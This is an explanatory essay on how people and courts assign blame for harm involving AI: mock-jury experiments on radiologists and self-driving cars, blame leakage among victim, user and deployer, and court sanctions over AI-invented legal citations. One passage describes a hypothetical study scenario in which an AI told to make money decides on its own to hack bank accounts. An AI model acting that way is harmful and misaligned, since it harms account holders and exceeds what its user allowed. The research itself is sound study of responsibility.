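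On this model, an objector to AI sees two broken norms in hospital B, the wrong dose and the use of AI. The doctor used AI on purpose, so any blame for that depends on her reasons, such as having more time for patients. The wrong dose was an accident, so any blame for it depends on whether she had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. The objector's judgment becomes distorted if their view of the software changes the answers to those two questions. An inquiry would be more likely to notice this if it recorded its answer to each question separately.

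In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman questions whether people work through the questions in this order, because blame and causal judgement may influence each other. That would allow for the exaggeration that Alicke's culpable control theory describes. Malle and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence about obligation, because most experiments give everyone the same clear duty.

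In a recent test, the model was good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, then had them divide the fault in percentages. When the model ranked one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when a juror had given identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for shuffled shares. Some of the unexplained differences in shares may come from degrees of carelessness that a yes or no can't express, and some could come from jurors' likes and dislikes.

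### Why experiments on shared blame disagree

Experiments on who is blamed when a person and a machine cause harm together seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments gave participants different stories and asked different questions about them.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian. In some, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to swerve and the backup failed to step in.

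When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by about 63 points, while being human rather than a machine raised it by about three, which could easily be chance. When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

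The gap arose because participants blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. A machine acting as main driver received an average blame rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. One weakness is that the machine's rating was an average of separate ratings for the car and its manufacturer, and people may have judged the two differently.

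*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) examined cars with only one driver. In two studies with 198 and 317 participants, each person read several stories about crashes caused by either a human driver or an automated car. People blamed the automated car more than the human for the same mistakes. The difference was small, and in the second study it was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

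Blame for both kinds of driver fell as the situations became harder. In the second study it averaged about 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for unfamiliar ones and 47 for complex ones, which fits the idea that capacity matters. But participants also thought the same situations were harder for machines, and that machines were more likely to make a mistake. If only capacity counted, both beliefs should have lowered the blame on the machine. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard.

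Their data give little support to the idea that disapproval explains the extra blame. Participants with more trust in automated cars blamed the car more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame. Trust isn't the same as moral approval, but if hostility to the technology caused the extra blame, the people who trusted it least should have blamed the car most.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who chose to do harm. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In another version, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts, and the ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

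They then swapped the roles, with an AI telling a person to make money and the person deciding to hack the accounts. Blame for the person averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. People blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime, but less than they blamed a human who chose the same crime.

Participants also blamed the user less when the story listed more parties. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one more didn't require blaming another less. An incident report that lists the software, its supplier and the hospital's purchasing department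 may therefore make the doctor look less guilty than a report naming only the doctor.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments in which 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants didn't know which member had caused it. They divided responsibility between the two with a slider, and gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a colleague. This was true whether the harm was serious or minor, and even when participants imagined being the employee.

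On a slider like this, every point that the AI doesn't get goes to the person. The person's higher share may mean only that people think software can't carry much responsibility, not that they think worse of the person's conduct. The researchers found some support for this. Participants also said the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and this belief accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in the person's share in the second experiment. The researchers measured the belief in the same sitting as responsibility, so participants may partly have been justifying an answer they had already given.

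| Study | Who went wrong in the story | Comparison | Who got more blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awad and colleagues | Both drivers | Human and machine sharing a car | The human |
| Franklin and colleagues | The only driver | Human driver and automated car, in separate groups | The machine, slightly |
| Carro and Lagnado | The AI, which chose to hack | The AI and its user | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | Whoever chose to hack | A human and an AI making the same choice, in separate groups | The human |
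| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* | Unknown | An employee beside an AI and one beside a colleague | The employee beside the AI |

People seem to blame a machine heavily when it acts alone or chooses the harm itself, and to shift the blame to a person who was supposed to be watching. The error in Hospital B's letter is most like the case of the car in which both drivers failed, because the software wrote the wrong dose and the doctor didn't catch it. These results suggest that even people with no objection to AI would blame the doctor more than the software.

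People are sometimes blamed for harm they had little chance to prevent. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* reports a Delft University of Technology study in which the human driver of a partly automated car got most of the blame, even for crashes that no driver could reasonably have avoided. This is hard to reconcile with the path model, in which people who could not have prevented an accident should escape blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls the human in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

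Disapproval of people who use AI could produce the same pattern. But in the bank experiments the employee hadn't chosen to work with the AI, so participants had less reason to disapprove of the employee. None of the experiments in the table measured whether participants objected to AI on moral grounds.

### Mock juries and the radiologist who missed a bleed

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, often work with software that marks suspicious images. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

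The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had help from an AI system that had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 282 new participants judged the brain bleed case. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old patient had signs of a stroke, and doctors needed to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that dissolves clots. The radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient received the drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage. In both versions of the case, the AI had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist either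 looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, or looked at it both before and after seeing the flag.

| Version of the brain bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |
| Follow-up: AI found the bleed, radiologist looked once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
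| Follow-up: AI found the bleed, radiologist looked before and after | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

Bernstein calls the higher figure when the AI had found the bleed an "AI penalty". The name could mislead, because jurors didn't penalise the radiologist for using AI. The fairest test compares the radiologist who worked without AI with the one whose AI also missed the bleed. Both made the same mistake with the same result, but only one used AI. If jurors had disapproved of using AI to read scans, they should have sided with the patient more often when the radiologist used it. Instead, they did so slightly less often, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

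Jurors blamed the radiologist for overruling a correct warning. This fits the path model, since a warning makes the harm easier to foresee and gives the doctor another chance to prevent it. It also fits the results of Tacconelli and colleagues, whose participants thought better of a doctor who accepted an AI's standard advice than of one who rejected it. Both findings suggest that people expect doctors to take AI seriously, which is nearly the opposite of disapproving of it.

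Part of the penalty is probably justified. In an invented example, half the bleeds radiologists miss are easy to see and half are faint, and the AI finds 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the faint ones. If the AI found a bleed that the radiologist missed, there is a 70% chance that it was easy to see, and so that the radiologist was careless. If the AI missed it too, the chance is only 8%. A sensible juror would therefore blame the radiologist more if the AI found the bleed, and much less if the AI also missed it.

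Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed. When the AI missed it too, jurors were hardly more lenient until the researchers told them the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it passed as normal that contain an abnormality. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them show a bleed, the rate is 1%. After jurors learned the rate, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third.

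Bernstein thinks the reason is that people often regard AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right. That could explain why jurors found it inexcusable to overrule the AI. It explains less well how they judged the case where the AI also missed the bleed, because jurors who believed the AI was nearly perfect should have concluded that the bleed was almost impossible to see. Perhaps many of them didn't treat the AI's miss as evidence about the scan until they were given a number and thought about it.

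The error rate also matters when the AI raises an alarm. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those and 90 of the healthy scans, then 90 of its 108 flags are false. A radiologist who overrules a flag at random will be right five times out of six. A jury that knows only that the AI was right about one injured patient can't take this into account. Brown University reports that jurors who knew the AI made mistakes were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. Telling jurors the rate doesn't just help the defence, because false alarms affect how far a careful doctor should rely on a flag. Overruling a system with very few false alarms would be harder to defend.

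Looking at the scan twice brought the radiologist's position back to roughly where it was without AI, although this compares results from two separate studies. The researchers didn't test why. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for taking more care, or they may have been impressed that the radiologist reached the same conclusion independently. The reason matters for practice, because if jurors were crediting extra care, a second look after the flag might work just as well as a look before it.

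Neither study included a version in which a human colleague spotted the bleed and the radiologist overruled the colleague. Jurors might judge that radiologist just as harshly, in which case the penalty would not be specific to AI. Or they might trust an AI's warning more than a person's. The comparison would be realistic, since in several countries two radiologists already read some cancer screening images.

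The penalty could still affect patients. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them in court. If they go along with false alarms to protect themselves, patients get unnecessary tests and everybody pays for them. Reading every scan twice offers some protection, but Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that it takes longer.

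Like other vignette studies, these may not reliably predict real verdicts. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the results could still affect those settlements, because lawyers base them partly on what they expect a jury to do.

### Where the blame goes when AI can't be at fault

Jurors in the radiology study could find only the radiologist liable. Nguyen and colleagues first let their 199 mock jurors blame the AI as well, then removed that option. Each juror judged two of four invented cases. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had obtained from a chatbot. In the third, an unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI system deleted a business's data.

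Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that provided it (the deployer) and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

Jurors blamed the AI in 40% of judgements about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. In the first two cases, the researchers had made the deployer's conduct part of the cause of the harm, and in the other two they had not. General hostility to AI would have produced more even results. Jurors who thought of AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 for the two measures.

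In the manuscript case, three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked jurors to divide the fault again among the other three parties.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
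| One | 10% | 55% | 35% | The deployer took all of it |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| A third | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and user took all of it, and part of the deployer's share |

Nguyen and colleagues say "blame leakage" occurs when blame moves to the victim or user. If the deployer should take the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If scaling up everyone's share counts as fair instead, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

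Which figure matters depends on what an AI resembles in law. If it resembles an employee, the 73% is relevant, because an employer normally takes on all of an employee's fault. The 27% fits better if the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, since American courts and statutes that reassign the unpaid share usually divide it in proportion to the others' fault. Even the 27% may slightly overstate the effect of removing the AI, because people who fill in percentages twice rarely give exactly the same answers, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

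Disapproval of AI use doesn't easily explain why blame shifted to victims, because somebody else was operating the AI in these cases. It may partly explain why blame shifted to users. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a version of the cases in which a person did the AI's work, and they didn't ask jurors whether they thought using AI was wrong. Jurors may instead have blamed the nearest person who could have prevented the harm.

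A small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot. If a victim has lost $100,000 and the jury raises her share of the fault from 10% to 25%, her compensation would fall by a further $15,000 in most American states. A few states follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. Others deny compensation once the victim's share reaches about half. Shifting blame from the deployer to the user can also reduce what a victim receives, because an ordinary user is less likely to be able to pay.

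In the last part of the experiment, the researchers taught jurors the rules and showed them how much money each division would produce. Few jurors then moved a share across a threshold that changed who would pay. This happened in 10 of 258 judgements under rules with such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one.

The jurors who did cross a threshold rarely mentioned money. One lowered the victim's share from 20% to nothing, explaining that the victim couldn't have foreseen what happened. Another lowered it from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. Malle and colleagues argue that having to give reasons helps keep people honest when they assign blame. But these jurors may have chosen the result first and then found the reasons, though there were too few to show how common that is.

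Nguyen and colleagues propose changing the law so that a victim could collect full compensation from either the deployer or the user if both had been careless. A company would then no longer benefit when a jury moved the AI's blame to a user with no money. The rule wouldn't help victims in the 23 judgements where the AI's blame had gone to the victim alone.

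## Courts and citations to cases that do not exist

Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on false material from an AI system, usually a citation to a court decision that does not exist. Judges publish their reasons, which hospitals and employers rarely do, so these cases are the best record of how a real institution treats AI errors. But the errors also affect the judges themselves, because they and their clerks have to search for the missing decisions.

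### The duty to check

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. An American citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume and page where the decision appears in a published series. A hallucinated citation is one that an AI system made up. Sometimes every part of it is false, and sometimes the volume and page lead to a different case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" that leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

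In US federal trial courts, the main duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Appeals courts rely on similar powers, including the power to discipline lawyers for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar. These rules apply whether or not the signer used AI. An invented decision is not existing law, and a signer who looked it up would have found nothing.

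### From a warning to losing the case

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, one of which listed a real judge among its authors. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that one of the lawyers testified he thought "F.3d", the abbreviation for a standard series of federal decisions, meant "federal district, third department". The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, based on what he called "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, according to Reuters' *New York lawyers sanctioned for using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief* (2023).

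Penalties since then have ranged widely.

| Decision | What was wrong | What the lawyers did when challenged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, June 2023) | Invented cases | Defended them | $5,000 fine |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026) | Invented cases | Deleted the cases but kept the claims about the law that they had supported | Claims dismissed, and $110,204 in penalties and legal fees |
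| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | 16 false quotations and 5 other misstatements | Blamed public case databases, and admitted using AI only when asked directly | $2,500 fine |
| *Dec v. Mullin* (Seventh Circuit, March 2026) | Two invented cases and a false quotation | Apologised, and denied using AI | Public admonishment |
| *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, April 2026) | Three false quotations and two misstated decisions | Admitted using AI and accepted responsibility | Loss of fee, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
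| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, June 2026) | Invented cases and false quotations | Repeatedly denied using AI | $2,500 fine each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Courts have continued to impose penalties across this range. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already ended the case over those citations. In November, a Delaware judge sanctioned two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

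### The Sixth and Seventh Circuits

US federal appeals courts in neighbouring regional circuits decided *Dec* and *Farris* within a week of each other. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, reads the decisions as a disagreement about how severely to punish lawyers.

In *Dec v. Mullin*, which FindLaw publishes in full, the lawyer was a former chief immigration judge. She told the court that she had no idea how to use AI and had presumably copied the passage from an older brief, which she couldn't find. The judges found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. They mentioned this and her apology when explaining why they went no further than a public admonishment.

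In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appointed to represent a man appealing his prison sentence promptly admitted that a staff member had used CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by the legal publisher Westlaw, to draft the briefs. The lawyer had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges acknowledged his candour but still denied him his fee and removed him from the case.

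The lawyer who admitted using AI received a heavier penalty than the one whom judges believed when she denied it. This is what we should expect if judges disapprove of AI use. But the errors in *Farris* also mattered more. They concerned the issue on appeal, which was whether Farris deserved a longer sentence for leading others in a drug crime. His lawyer claimed that the court had reversed such an increase in an earlier case, when it had upheld it. The court then had to find a new lawyer and restart the briefing while Farris waited. A judge with no opinion about AI could also have punished Farris's lawyer more severely.

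The Seventh Circuit isn't always lenient. In June 2026, it fined a lawyer $5,000 over two briefs that Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, describes as "riddled with" fabrications from ChatGPT. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026), the court also referred the matter to the state's disciplinary body but only admonished another lawyer, who had done the writing. If the judges had mainly objected to drafting with AI, the writer would have been the more obvious person to fine.

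### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected these decisions since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the list in October, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About a fifth of the lawyers' cases (116) were marked as leading to a professional sanction. A dollar amount appeared in 158, with a median of $3,000.

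Charlotin normally includes a decision only if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but never confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. Each decision counts as one case, whether it led to a warning or a dismissal.

Charlotin states that his database does not track all fake citations. If a lawyer misquotes a decision without using AI and a judge warns her, the case is not supposed to be included. The database therefore has no comparison group, and can't show whether courts would have treated the same error more gently if the lawyer had not used AI. It also doesn't count AI-assisted filings that had no errors or whose errors nobody noticed, so it can't give an error rate.

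Even the AI label is often uncertain. For 321 of the 587 lawyers' cases, the database lists the AI tool as "implied". In *Coomer v. Lindell*, for example, a judge suspected AI partly because this was "not the kind of mistake a human attorney would make" (Spill's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*). If judges infer AI use from how bad a mistake is, some of the worst human mistakes will end up among the AI cases. Lee (2026) warns that his British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, also mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases.

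The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the figures for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

### Old errors and invented cases

*New Panic Over Old Mistakes*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, suggests that judges are treating a familiar problem as a new one. It says penalties for AI errors may partly reflect a perception of AI as cheating, or ideas about how "real" legal writing should be done. Lawyers have long reused old documents without updating them and cited decisions for points those decisions don't support. Wrong citations are so common that legal publishers have policies for correcting them. The columnist thinks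 the change is that errors now spread faster. The column's suggestion about motives is close to the claim that moral disapproval distorts judgement, but it is a guess, because the column doesn't compare penalties.

In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the Princeton researchers say that invented citations were "exceedingly rare before generative AI". They do cite one from 2009, in Puerto Rico. Their longer paper sorts false citations into five kinds:

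- The cited case does not exist.
- The case name belongs to one decision, and the volume and page to another.
- The decision is right but the page is wrong.
- The quoted words do not appear in the decision.
- The decision does not support the point that the lawyer cites it for.

The paper also contains evidence about lawyers' errors before ChatGPT. To test citation-checking software, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. An AI agent based on GPT-5 also flagged passages they had not altered. When they checked those flagged for invented cases, mismatched names or misquotations, they found 17 clear mistakes by the original lawyers. Seven were misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, five were wrong volume or page numbers, and five were misquotations, mostly of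 a word or two.

None was confirmed to be invented. The researchers couldn't find the cases cited in three other citations, but they weren't confident that the cases didn't exist. One of these citations may be a misprint, since the name of the series is missing a letter. The excerpts contained about 4,200 citations, so even if all three cases were invented, they would be well under 1% of the total.

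By comparison, the researchers asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match. The rate was about 25% for early models, 1.23% for the best version from 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These were unedited drafts, which a careful lawyer would have corrected, and newer models may do better. Still, the gap is large enough to support the claim that AI made citations to invented cases far more common.

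The evidence from the old briefs has limits. The researchers chose appeals courts because they expected good work there, so filings in trial courts or by people without lawyers may have been worse. The invented citations they planted used made-up names for the published series, so they were easier to spot than plausible fakes. They also didn't check the agent's alarms about misstated decisions in the same way, so we don't know how often lawyers misrepresented real cases before AI, which is the old error most like those in *Farris*.

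So the columnist is right that most of these errors are old, but AI has made one of them much more common, as the Princeton researchers say. An invented case is also stronger evidence of carelessness than a typo. A lawyer who misquotes a real decision may have read it and copied it badly, but a lawyer who cites an invented one can't have read it. Judges can therefore blame a lawyer more for an invented case without disliking AI.

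It is harder to justify treating an old kind of error more harshly because AI produced it. In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, Garner writes that a bad citation suggested carelessness a decade ago and now suggests "abdication", meaning that the lawyer let a machine do the thinking. That inference will sometimes be fair, but a lawyer who misquotes a case through haste may now face the same suspicion. Garner is an authority on legal writing, but this is his observation about the profession, and he has no figures on how often it happens. He also expects subtler errors, such as reading a real decision too broadly, to escape notice as AI tools improve.

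### What judges say they are punishing

Judges regularly write that using AI is allowed. In *Fletcher*, Elrod (2026), chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully. The judges in *Farris* wrote that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions* reports that a federal judge in Georgia found nothing impermissible in drafting a brief with AI, but criticised the lawyer for failing to check it and for her "cavalier attitude".

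In nearly every case, courts penalize lawyers partly for failing to check their citations, and dishonesty afterwards often makes the penalty worse. Vaquill quotes the judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* as saying that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what they had done. In *Couvrette*, the judge called the quiet deletion of the fake cases a cover-up. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, discovered his false citations before a hearing, did not tell the court, and blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each plus the other side's fees. It listed their defiance of its order to explain themselves as an aggravating factor, along with earlier discipline for dishonesty (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake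 Citations*).

Punishing a lawyer for lying is different from punishing AI use, but the two are linked. Judges who suspect AI often ask whether the lawyer used it, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*. If lawyers expect people to think less of them for using AI, as the experiments on disclosure suggest they should, they have a reason to deny it, and some will receive a heavier penalty for the denial. They have less reason to lie about a paralegal's typing error. Disapproval of AI in the legal profession could therefore increase penalties even if the judges themselves don't share it.

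Judges' published reasons may also be incomplete, because a judge who finds AI-written briefs distasteful is unlikely to write that down, and may sincerely believe that the failure to check explains the penalty. One test is whether judges also penalize people who didn't use AI. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, describe *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers over five invented citations in two routine motions. One had added them with ChatGPT, against his firm's policy, and the other two didn't know. The judge reprimanded all three, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and made them send her order to their clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases. If she had been punishing AI use itself, she would have had little reason to treat the other two the same way.

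Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think the penalty was excessive because the motions stated the law correctly and the other side suffered little harm. They compare it with *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which false AI citations remained even after the judge had questioned two of them. The judge in that case ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000 but declined to punish or name any individual lawyer. The contrast shows that judges disagree about the purpose of sanctions, including how far to make an example of someone, but not that the Alabama judge was biased against AI.

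Artigliere and Hamilton also quote Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who believes many judges have overreacted. He thinks missing an AI's mistake is much like missing a junior lawyer's, and says he is not "as deeply offended as everybody else". His remark is direct evidence that at least one judge thinks offence plays a part in these decisions.

### When judges make the same mistake

Judges have also signed orders containing false citations, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that such orders are now among the documented cases. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that had apparently relied on cases invented by AI and cited by one of the parties. Charlotin lists a decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained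 two false quotations and seemed to involve AI.

In these cases, the remedy was to cancel the order. Artigliere and Hamilton observe that judges who withdraw faulty orders are generally not treated as having acted in bad faith, even when their staff caused the error by using AI without authorisation. Yet a false citation can do more harm in an order than in a brief, because an order decides someone's rights and the other side can't simply point out the mistake in a reply.

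This leniency toward judges doesn't fit well with a general moral objection to AI, which should apply to them at least as strongly as to lawyers. But judges are rarely punished for ordinary legal errors either, since the usual remedy is an appeal. It would be more informative to compare how AI errors and other errors are treated within each profession.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of penalties for similar citation errors made with and without AI. A few cases offer limited evidence, because judges suspected AI and then found a human cause. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual Personal Insurance Company* (Eastern District of Missouri, 2025), an insurer's lawyer filed a motion with wrong case names, dates and courts. She blamed typing errors and poor eyesight, but the judge at first found this explanation not credible. A technical audit later persuaded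 him that the errors had probably not come from AI. He still imposed a $1,000 sanction and ordered payment of the legal fees that the errors had caused. Charlotin nevertheless listed the case with the AI tool as "implied".

In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a New Jersey court spent months investigating whether AI had invented some citations before learning that they came from a human paralegal. Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the court still issued a sanctions order. The case shows that judges can punish false citations made without AI. It doesn't show whether the penalty was lighter than it would have been with AI, and the court may have looked so closely because it suspected AI.

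A proper comparison would begin with every published order since about 2015 in which a US judge criticised a lawyer for a false citation, misquotation or misstated decision, whether or not AI was involved. Researchers who didn't know what caused the errors would record their type and number, whether they affected a disputed point, how honest the lawyer was afterwards, and any earlier discipline. They would also record the firm's size, because small firms may receive different penalties for reasons unrelated to AI. Pfefferkorn found, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, that about 90% of the firms in 114 American AI cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The researchers would then match AI cases with similar cases without AI and compare the penalties.

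About 27% of the lawyers' cases that Vaquill analysed had a dollar amount attached. If the true figure for similar errors without AI were 15%, researchers would need about 180 cases of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Finding 180 human-made errors as serious as the AI ones could be impossible, because invented cases used to be rare. Misquotations and misstated decisions are better errors to compare, since lawyers made both before AI.

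Older orders may also be unrepresentative. If judges used to ignore misquotations or correct them silently, the only old cases on record would be the ones that annoyed someone enough to write about them. Those cases would make past penalties look harsher than they typically were, which could hide a real difference in how judges treat AI errors.

An experiment with judges would avoid that problem. Researchers could give several hundred serving or retired judges the same invented file, containing three false quotations from real decisions and a prompt apology. Only the stated source of the quotations would vary, assigned at random as an AI tool, a paralegal, or an old brief that the lawyer had reused. In every version, the lawyer would have received the same warning that the source was unreliable and failed to check it. The judges would choose a penalty and rate how serious the error was. As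 in the discharge-letter experiment, researchers would measure the judges' moral objection to AI some weeks beforehand, to see whether those who object impose heavier penalties only when AI was the source.

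## When treating AI errors differently is justified

Real cases are rarely as closely matched as the versions in the proposed experiment with judges. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot has usually heard that chatbots invent cases, while a lawyer who relies on a paralegal may have had ten years of sound work from her. Differences like this can justify treating an AI error differently, but a reason to blame the lawyer more may not be a reason to consider the error more serious.

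### The debate over double standards

Philosophers have debated the related question of whether regulators should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that this double standard is hardly ever justified. Regulators often want to see the inner workings of a decision tool, but nobody asks that of a judge or a loan officer, whose stated reasons may not match what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues would set the standard by the stakes, so parole decisions would need close auditing whether a person or a program makes them, and film recommendations would need little. Their main exception is that regulators might fairly demand more of AI if it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

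People may demand more explanation for algorithms' decisions than for humans' partly because they wrongly believe they already understand how humans decide, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue in research that Young (2022) describes.

Defenders of a double standard reply that software is much easier to inspect and change than a brain, so engineers bear more responsibility for how the software decides. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose stability software relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed on Lion Air Flight 610, the software pushed the plane's nose down, and 189 people died. Investigators had to look at the design to find the fault.

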